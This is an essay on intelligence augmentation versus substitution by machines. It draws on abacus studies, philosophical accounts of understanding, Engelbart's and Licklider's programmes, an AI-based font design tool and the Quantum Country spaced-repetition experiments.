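# Building human understanding or bypassing it: two ways of adding machine intelligence to people

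## The difference between helping a person understand and thinking in their place

Intelligence augmentation is the use of tools, notations, methods and training to raise what a person can comprehend and solve. Tally sticks and maps did this long before computers, and in the 1960s the American engineer Douglas Engelbart made it the aim of a research programme. Machines can also help people get more done by substitution, in which the machine does the thinking and the person gets a result without needing to know how the machine reached it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended substitution to writing, reasoning and programming, which until recently required a person to do the thinking. People disagree about whether to welcome this, resist it, or join themselves more closely to the machines. Much of the disagreement depends on a few distinctions that are easiest to see in arithmetic.

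### One sum on two devices

A person can multiply 1,237 by 456 on a Japanese abacus or a calculator. Each column of beads on the abacus stands for one decimal place and has four beads worth one each and one bead worth five. The user breaks the problem into products of single digits, recalls each product from the times table, and adds it into the right columns. The 400 contributes 494,800, the 50 contributes 61,850, and the 6 contributes 7,422, so the beads end up showing 564,072. A calculator user presses nine keys and reads the same number.

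If both devices are taken away, a practised abacus user can often picture the beads and keep calculating, but the calculator user can do only what they could do before. The philosopher John Danaher, who used this sum in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes the difference to how much of the procedure each device exposes. An abacus user carries out the procedure by sliding the beads, so mastering the beads means learning the procedure. The calculator hides its procedure, so its user has nothing to rebuild in their head.

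Danaher was commenting on a distinction that David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, drew in Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016). Krakauer divides cognitive artifacts, the design researcher Donald Norman's term for devices that hold, display or process information, into complementary and competitive ones. Complementary artifacts, such as the abacus, the slide rule and the map, train their users, and an expert can eventually work from a mental copy instead of the object. Competitive artifacts, which for Krakauer include the mechanical calculator, GPS navigation and machine learning systems, also increase what a person can do, but without them "we are no better than when we started".

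Danaher's version of the definition adds that the user may end up less skilled, a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Someone who never learned long multiplication loses no skill by buying a calculator, but someone who used to do it daily and then stopped might. Danaher also doubts that two categories are enough. Pen and paper, for example, fit neither well, because most people think better with a notepad and never stop needing one, yet it does not do their thinking for them. Danaher prefers a spectrum, and compares the abacus to the training wheels on a child's bicycle.

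An older distinction fits the notepad better. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) separates effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* it, which the person keeps afterwards. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998) gives the example of a metronome. Playing the piano more evenly while the metronome ticks is an effect *with* it, and a better sense of rhythm afterwards is an effect *of* it.

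Krakauer sorts devices, whereas the distinction between effects with a tool and effects of a tool sorts effects, and one device can have many effects of both kinds. A notepad has large effects with it and probably some effects of it. Assisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task while the tool is available, shows the effects with a tool. Finding the effects of a tool requires taking it away and testing the person's unassisted ability on the same task or a similar new one. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the user's "mindful engagement", so a tool's design alone cannot determine what its users will learn. They also asked whether intelligence belongs to the person or to the person and machine together. On that question, defenders of the "extended mind" make the bold claim that tools outside the skull can be literal parts of a mind.

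### What abacus experts do without an abacus

Psychologists have tested whether people who use a mental abacus really picture one, mostly by distracting them while they calculate. Having to speak should disrupt their sums more if they calculate by silently talking to themselves than if they move beads in a mental picture.

Giyoo Hatano and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, which the review *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* describes. Experts added ten numbers of three to five figures each while an experimenter asked them questions. They could answer simple non-mathematical questions without slowing down or making more mistakes, but had great difficulty with mathematical ones. The same group tested three national champions in mental calculation, who could remember far more digits than other people but no more letters or names of fruit. That pattern fits the use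 of a mental picture of an abacus, which has places for digits but none for fruit, rather than a generally excellent memory.

Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, concluded that trained children in India split the picture of the abacus into columns and hold each column as a separate object in visual working memory, the short-term store for things seen or imagined. The children could manage three or four columns at once, about as many separate objects as people can usually hold there. Hand movement disturbed trained users much more than speech did, while speech badly disrupted untrained adults. The answer in the opening example, 564,072, fills six columns, so doing that sum mentally takes an expert like Hatano's, and an ordinary pupil would probably lose track of the beads.

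Experts who have stuck with the abacus for years may have had unusual minds to begin with. To address this, Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuo-Spatial Format*, randomly assigned 204 children at a charitable school in Vadodara, India, to two groups. They followed the children for three years from the beginning of second grade. One group of 100 had three hours a week of abacus training, at first mainly on the physical device and later increasingly in their heads. The other 104 had three hours a week of extra conventional mathematics, so both groups got the same amount of additional teaching.

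After three years, the abacus group was ahead by 0.60 standard deviations on the researchers' own arithmetic test (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.89). That is a sizeable effect of the abacus in Salomon's sense, but the training brought no lasting improvement in spatial working memory, mental rotation or abstract reasoning. Within the same school, the children who started with stronger spatial working memory gained a usable mental copy of the abacus and the advantage in arithmetic, while those in the weaker half did about as well as the children who had conventional lessons. Whether an artifact is complementary therefore seems to depend on its user as well as its design.

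Being able to do without a tool is not quite the same as understanding. Barner and colleagues also tested whether the children grasped place value, with problems such as filling the gap in 436 = 6 + __ + 30. The abacus group scored somewhat higher in the final year, by 0.28 standard deviations, but the interval around that estimate extended to zero, and the analysis of growth over time showed no reliable benefit. The researchers note that abacus teaching stresses rote calculation. A child may well be able to calculate by picturing an abacus and still have only a hazy idea of why carrying a one works.

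### What counts as understanding

Philosophers have no agreed definition of understanding, but Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), sort the main candidates into two families. Both apply to a "system", which can be a person, a machine or some combination. Model-based accounts define understanding by what the system has inside it, for instance a representation that mirrors how the parts of the real thing depend on one another. Ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do, such as make predictions, solve problems and say what would happen in a case that never arose.

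They compare the families with an invented case of two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of past measurements and reads off the matching row. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newtonian physics,

d = ½ × g × t²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula leaves out air resistance and the measurements do not, so on a particular test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%.

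On a model-based account, EQUATION still has the better understanding, because it contains the relation between time and distance. An object falls four times as far in twice the time, and LOOK-UP stores only rows of a table, not this relation. On an ability-based account, the answer depends on which ability matters. If it is the score on this test, LOOK-UP understands better. But LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION works as well as before, so anyone who counts handling new cases as part of the ability will favor EQUATION.

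Both families of definitions have problems. We would hesitate to say that a person understands Newton's law if they keep misapplying it, even if a brain scan showed the law stored in their head. And a system can score well without understanding the subject if its makers tuned it to the test. Chen and colleagues do not choose between the two families, and for most purposes there is no need to. They cite the philosopher James Woodward's idea that "seeing" how things connect means being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" That suggests a working definition that either camp could use. Understanding something is grasping how its parts depend on one another, well enough to say what would change if one part were different.

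A person who understands the formula can work out how far the object would fall on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, by changing *g*, which gives about a sixth of the distance. A person who has only the table would need new measurements from the Moon. Similarly, if the 4 in 1,237 × 456 becomes a 5, someone who understands place value can see that the answer goes up by 1,237 hundreds, or 123,700, without redoing the multiplication. Someone with only a calculator can find the same increase by keying in the new multiplication and subtracting the old answer, but this doesn't show them why it is right.

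The 83% and 76% are stipulated, so they can't be used to estimate how often the more accurate system involves less understanding in practice. They do show that this can happen, and that a person who wants the most correct answers may have good reason to choose that system.

### Storing a number and handing over the problem

Psychologists use "cognitive offloading" to mean moving part of a mental task onto something outside the head. In *Offloading?*, the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner complains that even leading scientists now misapply the term to AI. Someone who writes down 494,800 partway through a multiplication has offloaded a number. This frees working memory for the next step, and the person is still doing the mathematics. Someone who asks an AI system to write an essay has handed over the choice of what to argue and in what order. Kirschner calls this outsourcing, and it is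 a form of substitution. By the same reasoning, a writer who asks the system to criticise a draft does much more of the work than one who asks it to write the draft.

The distinction is sound, but Kirschner puts the calculator on both sides of it, first among the tools that do not think for their users and a few paragraphs later, next to GPS, among the examples of outsourcing. Both descriptions are fair, because who does the thinking depends on the task. For an engineer checking whether a beam will hold, the multiplication is a minor step and the thinking is in knowing what to multiply. For a ten-year-old learning to multiply, the multiplication is the whole exercise.

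Even a tool that only stores information changes how a person does a task a little. Giardino (2025), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, reports the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's view that someone with a shopping list uses a different set of skills to get the groceries, and that the list does not change their memory at all. This seems harmless, since reciting "eggs, milk, flour" on the way to the shop was never worth much, but it is less obviously harmless when a person stops weighing evidence.

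### When the human part does no work

One can also treat the person and the machine as a single system and ask what the pair understands. Chen and colleagues allow for this, and point out that no one member needs to have the understanding. We can ask, for example, whether the scientific community understands something that no single scientist fully grasps. But a pair can also do well because one member does everything, as when a person multiplies with a calculator and only presses the keys.

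A human part of a combined system is vestigial when it no longer does any of the work that matters. The term comes from biology, where it describes organs that remain after losing their use, such as a kiwi's wings. A rough test is to replace the person with something that contributes nothing and see whether the results get worse. Suppose an official signs off every recommendation an AI system makes. If automatic approval would have produced the same decisions, the official's judgement is vestigial, even if the decisions are good. But people can disagree about which work matters. The official might add nothing to the accuracy of the decisions but still have chosen their purpose or have the power to stop the process.

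When a tool has taken over one kind of mental work, people have often moved on to another. Writing took over much of the work of memory, and readers used the freed effort for other things. Danaher accepts this history but doubts that it guarantees the pattern will continue, because if machines come to do better than people in every cognitive domain, "there may be no niches to find".

The more closely a machine is coupled to a person, the harder it is to see which of them is doing what. With a calculator, anyone can watch the problem go in and the answer come out. Krakauer, in Nautilus, worries about "prosthetic integration" with software that takes over a faculty, such as a GPS app that replaces the sense of direction or a health tracker that chooses meals. A brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both, could go much further. A hypothetical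 implant might detect the wish to know 1,237 × 456 and deliver "564,072" as a passing thought. The wearer's assisted performance would be perfect, but they might sincerely believe they had worked out the answer themselves, and an onlooker would see no keys or display to show that they hadn't.

Devices that only read from the brain raise the same difficulty in the other direction. Their software, the decoder, turns recorded signals into words, movements or commands, and a powerful enough decoder could add a lot that the signals didn't contain. An experimenter can't remove the person and run the rest of the system, as one could with the official and the rubber stamp, but would have to degrade the signal from the brain and see whether the output got worse.

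## Engelbart's programme for raising human comprehension

Engelbart set out his programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote for the US Air Force at the Stanford Research Institute. He thought that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or economic output, and that people had less and less time to solve them. He defined augmentation as raising a person's ability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it as far as they need to, and solve it. People could comprehend a problem faster or better, or comprehend one that used to be too complex, and their solutions could improve in the same three ways.

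Engelbart asked for a "mixture" of these gains and didn't specify how much of it had to be comprehension. Read strictly, his definition might even cover a machine that gives its user better answers without improving their understanding. His account of how people solve problems nearly rules out such a machine, or at least it did with the computers of 1962.

### A person and what they have learned to use

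People already rely on many aids to thinking, which Engelbart sorted into four kinds. Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers. Language covers the concepts into which a person divides the world, as well as the words and signs for them. Methodology is how a person goes about a task, and training gives them the skill to use the other three effectively. Engelbart called the person and these aids together the H-LAM/T system, for human, language, artifacts, methodology and training.

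To write an important memo, for example, a person needs something to write with, the concept of a memo, a way to plan, draft and distribute it, and practice. Someone with the same natural abilities who had grown up without these could not write the memo, just as they could not drive a car through traffic.

Engelbart wanted to redesign all four together because a change in one makes new versions of the others useful. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-shaped reader attached. When the user sweeps the reader over a line of old typescript, the machine types the line again. At first this only saves retyping. But a writer who can quickly build a new draft from old ones can also change method, putting thoughts down in any order and sorting them out afterwards. It may then be worth keeping special files of material to reuse, which will require categories for the files and practice in using them.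 Engelbart complained that most people who considered computers as an aid to thought pictured only savings like the retyping.

Engelbart also expected each gain to make further gains possible. Better ways of handling symbols help a person form better concepts, which in turn help them devise more powerful ways of handling symbols. This is plausible, but Engelbart had no measurements of it, and the total gain from such a loop may be limited. If each round brought half the gain of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain.

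Engelbart used "mental structure" for whatever organisation of images, associations and concepts gives a person understanding. He assumed that the key decision in solving a complex problem comes from the person's mental structure at that moment. In his theory, the earlier filing, calculating and drawing of diagrams prepare that structure to produce the decision, so a better system leads to better solutions by improving a person's comprehension. He admitted that he didn't know how mental structures form, and wasn't sure whether developing one was more like tending a garden, coaching a basketball team or assembling a machine.

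Engelbart was willing to call his goal "intelligence amplification", a term he traced to the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, but he did not expect anyone's native intelligence to rise. He attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole H-LAM/T system, but the comprehension to the human.

### The pencil and the brick

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart proposed what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis: the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. In his account, humans began with bare concepts, then learned to use symbols in their heads, so that a shepherd could remember the number twenty-seven instead of the look of twenty-seven sheep. Later they drew symbols in sand and on paper. A computer with a screen would begin a fourth stage,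 in which a machine rearranges the symbols as fast as the user can ask.

Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick to give people a worse writing tool, since giving them a much better one was difficult. Writing became slower and less precise, hurried writers had to make their letters bigger, and writing a passage twice tired the arm. He then asked how a civilisation with no better tool would have developed. He thought that its commerce and government would have kept records very differently, and that the effort of writing out long calculations and careful arguments would have discouraged people from trying new concepts.

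The brick shows that a bad tool makes writing laborious. It is disputed whether people who find writing laborious end up thinking differently, and Engelbart had only a plausible story that they do. He mentioned one counter-argument, that when people often need a concept that is hard to put into words, their language will evolve to make it easier to express. People with brick pencils might also have trained their memories or relied more on talking.

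The abacus trial in Vadodara properly tested a smaller claim than Engelbart's. Abacus training changed how children handled numbers, and the trial found gains in arithmetic but not in abstract reasoning. This suggests that a new way of handling symbols may improve the work it was designed for without making the user cleverer in general. It doesn't refute Engelbart, because he was writing about whole cultures over long periods.

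### The architect and the clerk

Engelbart used fiction to show what working with such a system would be like. An architect sits at a screen three feet across, with a keyboard, a pointer and a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". He calls up a view of a steep hillside, tries out an excavation, and specifies a six-inch floor slab and eight-foot concrete walls. He studies the building as it takes shape on the screen and makes changes. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Later it combines the daily routines of the future occupants to show where they will get in one another's way. The architect can store the design with the reasoning behind it, so that a builder or client can explore it and add notes.

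The clerk substitutes for the architect in much of this scene. The architect doesn't calculate the angle of the sun and needn't know how to. But he thought to ask about glare, and he can learn how it depends on the design by moving the window and asking again. Leaving the trigonometry to the clerk helps him understand the design sooner.

In a longer scene, a guide called Joe shows a visitor how to work on an argument. The visitor's rambling remarks appear on the screen, and Joe links each statement to the ones it depends on. The computer can then draw the argument as a network, and the visitor can point to any statement to see what supports it and what follows from it. Joe explains that writing on paper forces statements into a single sequence, a structure arguments seldom have.

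Joe also demonstrates how to name and define a new category. This time the computer asks the questions, Joe answers by pointing at the screen, and after a little over a minute he has a definition. He doesn't have to remember the rules of the analysis, and cheerfully says the computer is in "the executive seat". He compares the system to an assistant who helps an inventor carry out routines that neither understands as a whole. So Engelbart did not require people to understand every process they used. But Joe still decides what needs defining, and he can take the definition apart afterwards if he doesn't like it.

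### Using the tools to build better tools

Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first, in particular those building the system. A programmer can work on realistic problems alone and has a simple test of the result: whether the program runs. The main attraction was that every improvement would help the team make the next one. Engelbart described this as the research lifting itself by its bootstraps, and the strategy became known as bootstrapping. He wanted to begin with one or more groups of four to six people. Once they had shown that the idea worked, one team would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for people outside the project.

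By 1962 Engelbart wanted only enough formal method to tell whether something had improved and which of two innovations was more valuable. Not long before, he would have insisted on controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. He expected good tools to make the team obviously quicker at writing programs and finding flaws in existing ones. If no gain was obvious after a year or so, he thought it would be time to bring in "more science".

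This is a sensible way to build things quickly, but not a good way to find out how much they help other people. The programmers who designed the tools, and had the most practice with them, would also judge them. Their speed with the system running also measures assisted performance, and the plan included no test of what they could do without it. Engelbart came closest to such a test in the fiction, where Joe says the team tried taking the instant dictionary away from some advanced procedures and "the result was a mess". If that had really happened, it would have shown that people had come to depend on the dictionary, but not whether they had learned from it.

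### The 1968 demonstration and what the industry kept

On 9 December 1968, at a computer conference in San Francisco, Engelbart gave a live 90-minute demonstration of NLS ("oN-Line System"), which his group had built. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968), a paper for the same conference, describes the laboratory's computer, which had about 200 kilobytes of working memory to share among its users. Charles Irby, an engineer in the audience, recalls in *Doug Engelbart Introduction* that he was "completely blown away" and went to find Engelbart's colleague Bill English afterwards to offer his help.

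*A USB interface to the "Mother of All Demos" keyset* (2025) lists the mouse, hypertext, shared documents and windows among the innovations in the demonstration. The online book chapter *NLS, Augment, and Engelbart's actual proposal* also describes a video link to the laboratory in Menlo Park, thirty miles away, and text in collapsible outlines. The demonstration established that people could work with a computer in the way Engelbart had imagined, but it did not test whether they understood their problems any better as a result.

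Most of these features are now so ordinary that it is hard to see why they impressed people. TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* asks why the industry needed thirty years to bring them to large numbers of people. Cost was surely part of the reason, since the laboratory had spent $80,000 building its own display. The keyset, a device with five keys for one hand, did not catch on. The user typed a character by pressing several keys together, like a chord on a piano, and kept the other hand on the mouse.

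The usual explanation is that Engelbart expected people to train for a long time, while the market wanted machines that anyone could use at once. Slate (2015) reports that he believed the consumer market had only been selling people tricycles by favouring simple devices over "learnable" ones. In 1962 he had allowed that some projects might consider changes requiring "years of special training", or even special drugs.

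But the keyset itself was fairly easy to learn. In tests from the early 1960s, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, temporary secretaries mastered it in under two hours. A former NLS user remembers in *IDE Nostalgia* that becoming proficient took about two days, and that even this was a major barrier to selling the system. Becoming an expert with NLS also meant learning its commands and its many ways of viewing a document. Still, if two days was enough to put buyers off, they seem to have objected to almost any training that came before the benefits.

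The Doug Engelbart Institute argues that tricycles are easier to learn, but most of us moved on to bicycles anyway because the extra speed was worth it. That is true, but a child can see other children riding bicycles, while someone choosing a computer in the 1980s had no easy way to see what they could do with a harder one after a month's practice. The piece in Slate makes a fair point for the other side, that without people like Steve Jobs of Apple, most of us might have been too intimidated to use a computer at all.

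Engelbart predicted in 1962 that an unguided market would change people's working habits only slowly and in small steps. He hoped that ambitious people would see others working more effectively and demand more radical equipment. In his terms, the industry adopted many of his artifacts but much less of the language, methodology and training meant to go with them. He would have expected weak results from this partial adoption, so such results do not test the full programme, which hardly anyone outside his laboratory tried.

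### Licklider's temporary partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already made a case for close work with computers, and Engelbart acknowledged it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) began with his attempt, in the spring and summer of 1957, to record what he actually did during the time he thought of as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the relations in them as soon as they were finished. When he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, no two had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the results before he could read off what he wanted to know in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it involved.

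Licklider knew that one person's log of his own work was a poor sample, and he gave up on recording everything because record-keeping was taking up most of his time. The 85 per cent is also less clear-cut because some of the time he called clerical may have helped him to understand. Somebody who has spent an afternoon reconciling six definitions of noise knows something about those experiments that a person handed the finished graph does not. The log can't show which hours he could have skipped without losing such knowledge.

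Licklider proposed that people would ask the questions, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that nobody had programmed for. They would also set the goals, "at least in the early years". Computers would turn the hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. They could also suggest courses of action and look for patterns, but would have a "clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

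That qualification matters because Licklider thought it quite possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does. He conceded that they would dominate in the distant future, partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, and claimed only that there would be a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be doing much militarily significant thinking on their own by 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. The 1980 date was decades too early, but AI systems can now do much of what he reserved for people, including forming hypotheses. People later argued about how long such an interim lasts in chess, where humans and machines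 competed as teams.

Licklider also noticed that in some large control systems, the remaining operators mostly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. They were already there "more to help than to be helped", and he refused to call this symbiosis. The systems would have failed without these operators, but would stop needing them once engineers automated the remaining jobs.

Engelbart's programme has no such end date. Licklider gave people the tasks they did better than machines, so their share of the work depends on what machines can do. Engelbart was trying to increase what a person can comprehend, and he expected improvements to continue until every discipline that might contribute had stopped advancing.

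### How much the case depended on weak machines

Engelbart had little evidence for this in 1962. He called his central claim a hypothesis and asked for a test of it and a measure of the gains, "if any". Apart from the brick, he had eight years of experience with note cards, whose notched edges let him pick out the ones on a given topic with a needle. When he tried to plan a memo with them, he found it tedious to copy and rearrange the statements, and he had trouble remembering why he had settled on some of them. He wanted links between cards, like the trails between documents that the engineer Vannevar Bush had imagined in 1945 for the memex, a microfilm desk.

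The cards and Licklider's log are good evidence that clerical work got in the way of two people's thinking, but they don't show how much better either would have thought without it. The impressive figures come from Joe, a character Engelbart invented, who says that three people using the system together are perhaps ten times as effective as three without it.

Engelbart's argument about mental structure has a different weakness, because it assumes that a human makes the decision that solves the problem. That was a safe assumption in 1962. The clerk in the fiction can check an argument for inconsistencies, but it is much less intelligent than any human assistant the team would hire, so anyone who wanted better solutions to hard problems had to improve some person's comprehension first. That is no longer necessary if an AI system can make the key decision itself. A client who only wants a sound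 house on a hillside would then have less need of an architect who understands why it is sound.

Bootstrapping has the same problem. Engelbart's loop depended on a few programmers, who would have to understand the tools to improve them. When AI systems can write the tools, the loop may speed up without anyone in it understanding more.

More capable machines could also serve Engelbart's purpose. He saw no need to wait for them but expected to use them when they came, and later designers with similar aims have built interfaces on machine-learning models. A cleverer clerk could find better objections to an argument and show the architect more of what depends on what. But the same clerk could also simply design the house, and then wanting a good house is no longer a reason to choose the help with comprehension. A person would need some further reason to want to comprehend. Engelbart's programme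 included the problems of diplomats and executives, which suggest one. Part of their work is to decide what outcome to aim for, and that is hard to do well in a situation they don't comprehend. Engelbart did not develop this argument, and he did not need it, because the computers he had could not design the house themselves.

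## Tools for thought and interfaces that teach new ways of thinking

People who continue Engelbart's project today usually call what they make "tools for thought". Unlike him, they have to explain what people would gain from a machine that only helps them think. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017), by an interface designer and a physicist, offers one explanation.

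Carter and Nielsen contrast two ideas of what computers are for. In the first, a person asks where an artillery shell will land or which move to play in Go, and the machine returns an answer. They call this outsourcing cognition, another name for substitution. In the second, the computer changes the representations and operations that the person thinks with. People invented words, maps and algebra, and absorbed them so thoroughly that they now think in them. Similarly, practised users of the image editor Photoshop can think "apply the clone stamp to that layer" (the clone stamp is a brush that copies one part of a picture over another), which nobody could have thought before the program existed. Carter and Nielsen accept that outsourcing is important, but find this transformation of thought more profound and want to use AI to bring about more of it.

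### Finding the direction of bold

The main example in "Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" is a tool for designing fonts. A letter on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe, one for each pixel. The tool uses a neural network that draws the letter from only 40 numbers, called latent variables. James Wexler trained the network on more than 50,000 fonts from the web, until each font in the collection could be closely reproduced by its own setting of the 40 numbers. Other settings produce plausible fonts that were not in the collection.

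Each font is therefore a point in a space with 40 dimensions, and the tool looks for useful directions in that space. To find the direction of boldness, it averages the points for several bold fonts, averages the points for several fonts that aren't bold, and subtracts the second average from the first:

b = average(z of bold fonts) − average(z of non-bold fonts)

Here *z* stands for a font's 40 numbers, and *b* is the "bolding vector". To make a new font bolder, the tool adds some amount *a* of this vector to the font's own numbers,

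z′ = z + a × b

and the network draws the letters for the new point. A larger *a* gives a bolder font and a negative one gives a lighter font. (The real tool uses a slightly more complicated kind of addition, which keeps the length of *z* the same.) Users can also make up their own directions. If they drag five to ten fonts with serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, into one box and five to ten without serifs into another, they get a slider for serifs.

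When the tool emboldens a capital A, it moves the crossbar down and thickens the inside of the letter more slowly than the outside, so the triangle at the top stays open and the letter stays legible. Someone who knew nothing about type might instead add pixels all round the edges, which would soon fill in the triangle. Professional designers make the same adjustments as the tool, but the network inferred them from the examples without anyone programming them.

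The results are crude. The network often leaves the tail off a capital Q, and too much bolding roughens the edges of letters and wears away their serifs. Designers also embolden serif and sans-serif fonts quite differently, so a single direction may not suit both. A direction can also have unintended effects. Tom White, who worked on similar models of faces, found that adding a "smile" also made a face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures.

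Carter and Nielsen expect users to absorb operations like these as new units of thought. This seems plausible for the sliders. After an afternoon with them, a user may start to see a font as lying partway between two others and wonder how it would look if it went further. But they won't necessarily learn why the bold A looks right. The tool keeps the triangle open without drawing attention to it, so in this respect it is more like a calculator than an abacus. Carter and Nielsen largely concede this, describing such principles as "merely implicit in the model" and saying that a better tool would identify them and show them to the user. They report no test of whether using the tool changed how anyone thought about type.

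Carter and Nielsen also address the worry that people who explore a space built from existing fonts will only produce clichés. They reply that most design work is skilful recombination anyway, and that a much stronger model might contain principles no human has discovered. They imagine training such a model on paintings from before cubism and finding cubism in it, but say this was far beyond the models they had.

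### Why a good interface may look strange

An interface that brings out the deepest principles of a subject might be hard to like at first. At a workshop in 1948, the physicists Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman each presented a theory of how light and matter interact. Schwinger used conventional algebra and won immediate acclaim, while Feynman mystified the audience with line drawings of particles meeting and parting. The theories were mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found they could do more with Feynman's diagrams. Schwinger's students at Harvard seemed at a disadvantage, and physicists elsewhere suspected them of using the diagrams in secret.

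Carter and Nielsen conclude that a representation will look strange if it shows relationships that people have never seen before. They think designers who insist on "user-friendly" software tend to assemble it from familiar parts, which teach the user very little. This may well be true, but Feynman succeeded, and many other strange notations must have been merely bad. Strangeness doesn't help anyone tell which ones are worth learning. Physicists at least had a common set of problems on which to compare the two methods, which people choosing software rarely have.

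Ordinary numerals are a more familiar case of a principle built into a notation. In *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, Andy Matuschak, a software designer formerly at Apple, and Nielsen (2019) point out that we use the same fact, 2 + 3 = 5, for the units when we add 72 and 83 and for the tens when we add 27 and 38. In Roman numerals these are two separate facts, II + III = V and XX + XXX = L. They imagine a Roman designer whose client, a tax collector, wants something better. Interviewing tax collectors and mathematicians would probably lead to tidier Roman numerals. The designer would also have to be one of the great mathematicians to reach our system in one leap. Matuschak and Nielsen admit that the story is fanciful, since several cultures contributed to the real invention, but use it to argue that the best tools for thought require original insight into their subject.

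They also like tools that let a reader change something and see what happens. The computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote an essay about inequality that contains its own simulation. In a simple version of such a model, people meet in pairs, pool their wealth and divide it between them at random. Norvig's results suggest that the starting distribution of wealth makes little difference in the long run and the rules of exchange matter much more. A reader who doubts this can change a line or two of the program and look for a starting distribution that does have a lasting effect. The reader can practice answering what-if questions directly, without learning the mathematics first.

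### An essay that keeps testing its readers

Matuschak and Nielsen's own tool is *Quantum Country*, an online introduction to quantum computing. The subject is hard partly because readers meet new terms and symbols so quickly that they forget the early ones before they need them. The first chapter therefore has 112 short questions built into the text. Readers answer in their heads, look at the correct answer, and mark whether they got it right.

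The system later emails readers to come back for a review. In the 2019 version, a reader who got a question right saw it again after five days, then after two weeks, then after a month. After five successful reviews, the gap was four months. A wrong answer moved the question back one step. Psychologists have long known that recalling something strengthens the memory, so each success allows a longer wait before the next test. A few minutes of review spread over several months can keep an answer in memory for years.

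Matuschak and Nielsen measured the results by the longest gap after which a reader still got each question right. After six rounds of review, most readers' gaps totaled about 6,000 days across the 112 questions, or about 54 days per question. They had spent around 95 minutes on reviews and about four hours reading the chapter.

Matuschak and Nielsen were impressed that these gaps grew exponentially while each round took about the same effort. But the schedule itself lengthens the gaps in roughly that way, and readers can't show that they remember something for 54 days until they have gone 54 days without a review. Matuschak and Nielsen recognized this problem, writing that if the first gap had been two months and readers had still remembered, the curve would have started high and shown no exponential growth. A later experiment with the schedule suggests that this partly explains the result.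 Matuschak reports in *Quantum Country’s high recall accuracy rates may mask forgetting because of cuing* that readers who got the easiest questions right while reading could wait two months for their first review and lose only a few percentage points.

In an early test of what the reviews add, 25 readers had to wait at least two weeks before reviewing eight of the questions, while another 16 reviewed them as usual. Accuracy on those questions fell from 91% to 87% in the first group and rose from 89% to 96% in the second. The groups were small, and each figure has a margin of error of three to five points. The first group also continued to review other questions that covered some of the same ideas.

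In *How Might We Learn?*, Matuschak (2024) reported a clearer comparison. He removed nine questions from the chapter for some readers and added them to those readers' reviews a month later. Most of these readers missed the three hardest questions, about 30% missed the middle three and about 15% missed the easiest three. Other readers practised the nine questions while reading and again a week later. After a month, at least 90% of them got each question right, and the extra round took less than a minute. This is good evidence that a little practice at the right time helps people remember answers. It is weaker evidence about readers who never returned, because the people tested were still doing reviews after a month.

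### Whether remembering the answers helps anyone understand

Many people object to memorising the details of quantum computing because they want to understand it and can look the details up. Matuschak and Nielsen reply that understanding depends on memory more than people realise. Students Nielsen helped with quantum mechanics often believed they were stuck on a deep idea, when they were actually unsure what every third word or symbol meant. He compares them to someone trying to write a beautiful sonnet in French with a vocabulary of 200 words. Matuschak and Nielsen also cite chess studies from the 1970s, which found that masters recognise between 25,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces and think in terms of these patterns, while beginners see single pieces.

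Experts remember a great deal, and a person who keeps forgetting the symbols won't get far, but learning the answers to 112 questions doesn't necessarily give someone what the expert has. A chess master learns the patterns by playing and analysing games, which also teaches them what to do with each pattern. Matuschak and Nielsen say only that their system might plausibly speed this up. They have encouraging reports from readers, including one who expected to get lost ten minutes into a technical seminar but followed it for 40 or 45 minutes. However, these readers liked the system enough to write about it, and nobody knows how they would have done after four hours with a good textbook.

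Matuschak has since become more critical of his own tool. In the 2024 talk, he said that once a question has come up a few times, he may recognise its wording and produce the answer without really thinking. He suspects that he then remembers the answer only when something cues it exactly as he practised. He doesn't always see which piece of knowledge a real problem calls for. In *Quantum Country users rarely forget after demonstrating five-day retention*, he also warns that recall rates are a misleading proxy for what he and Nielsen hoped to achieve. A later essay on his website is subtitled "Memory failures are often not the root problem".

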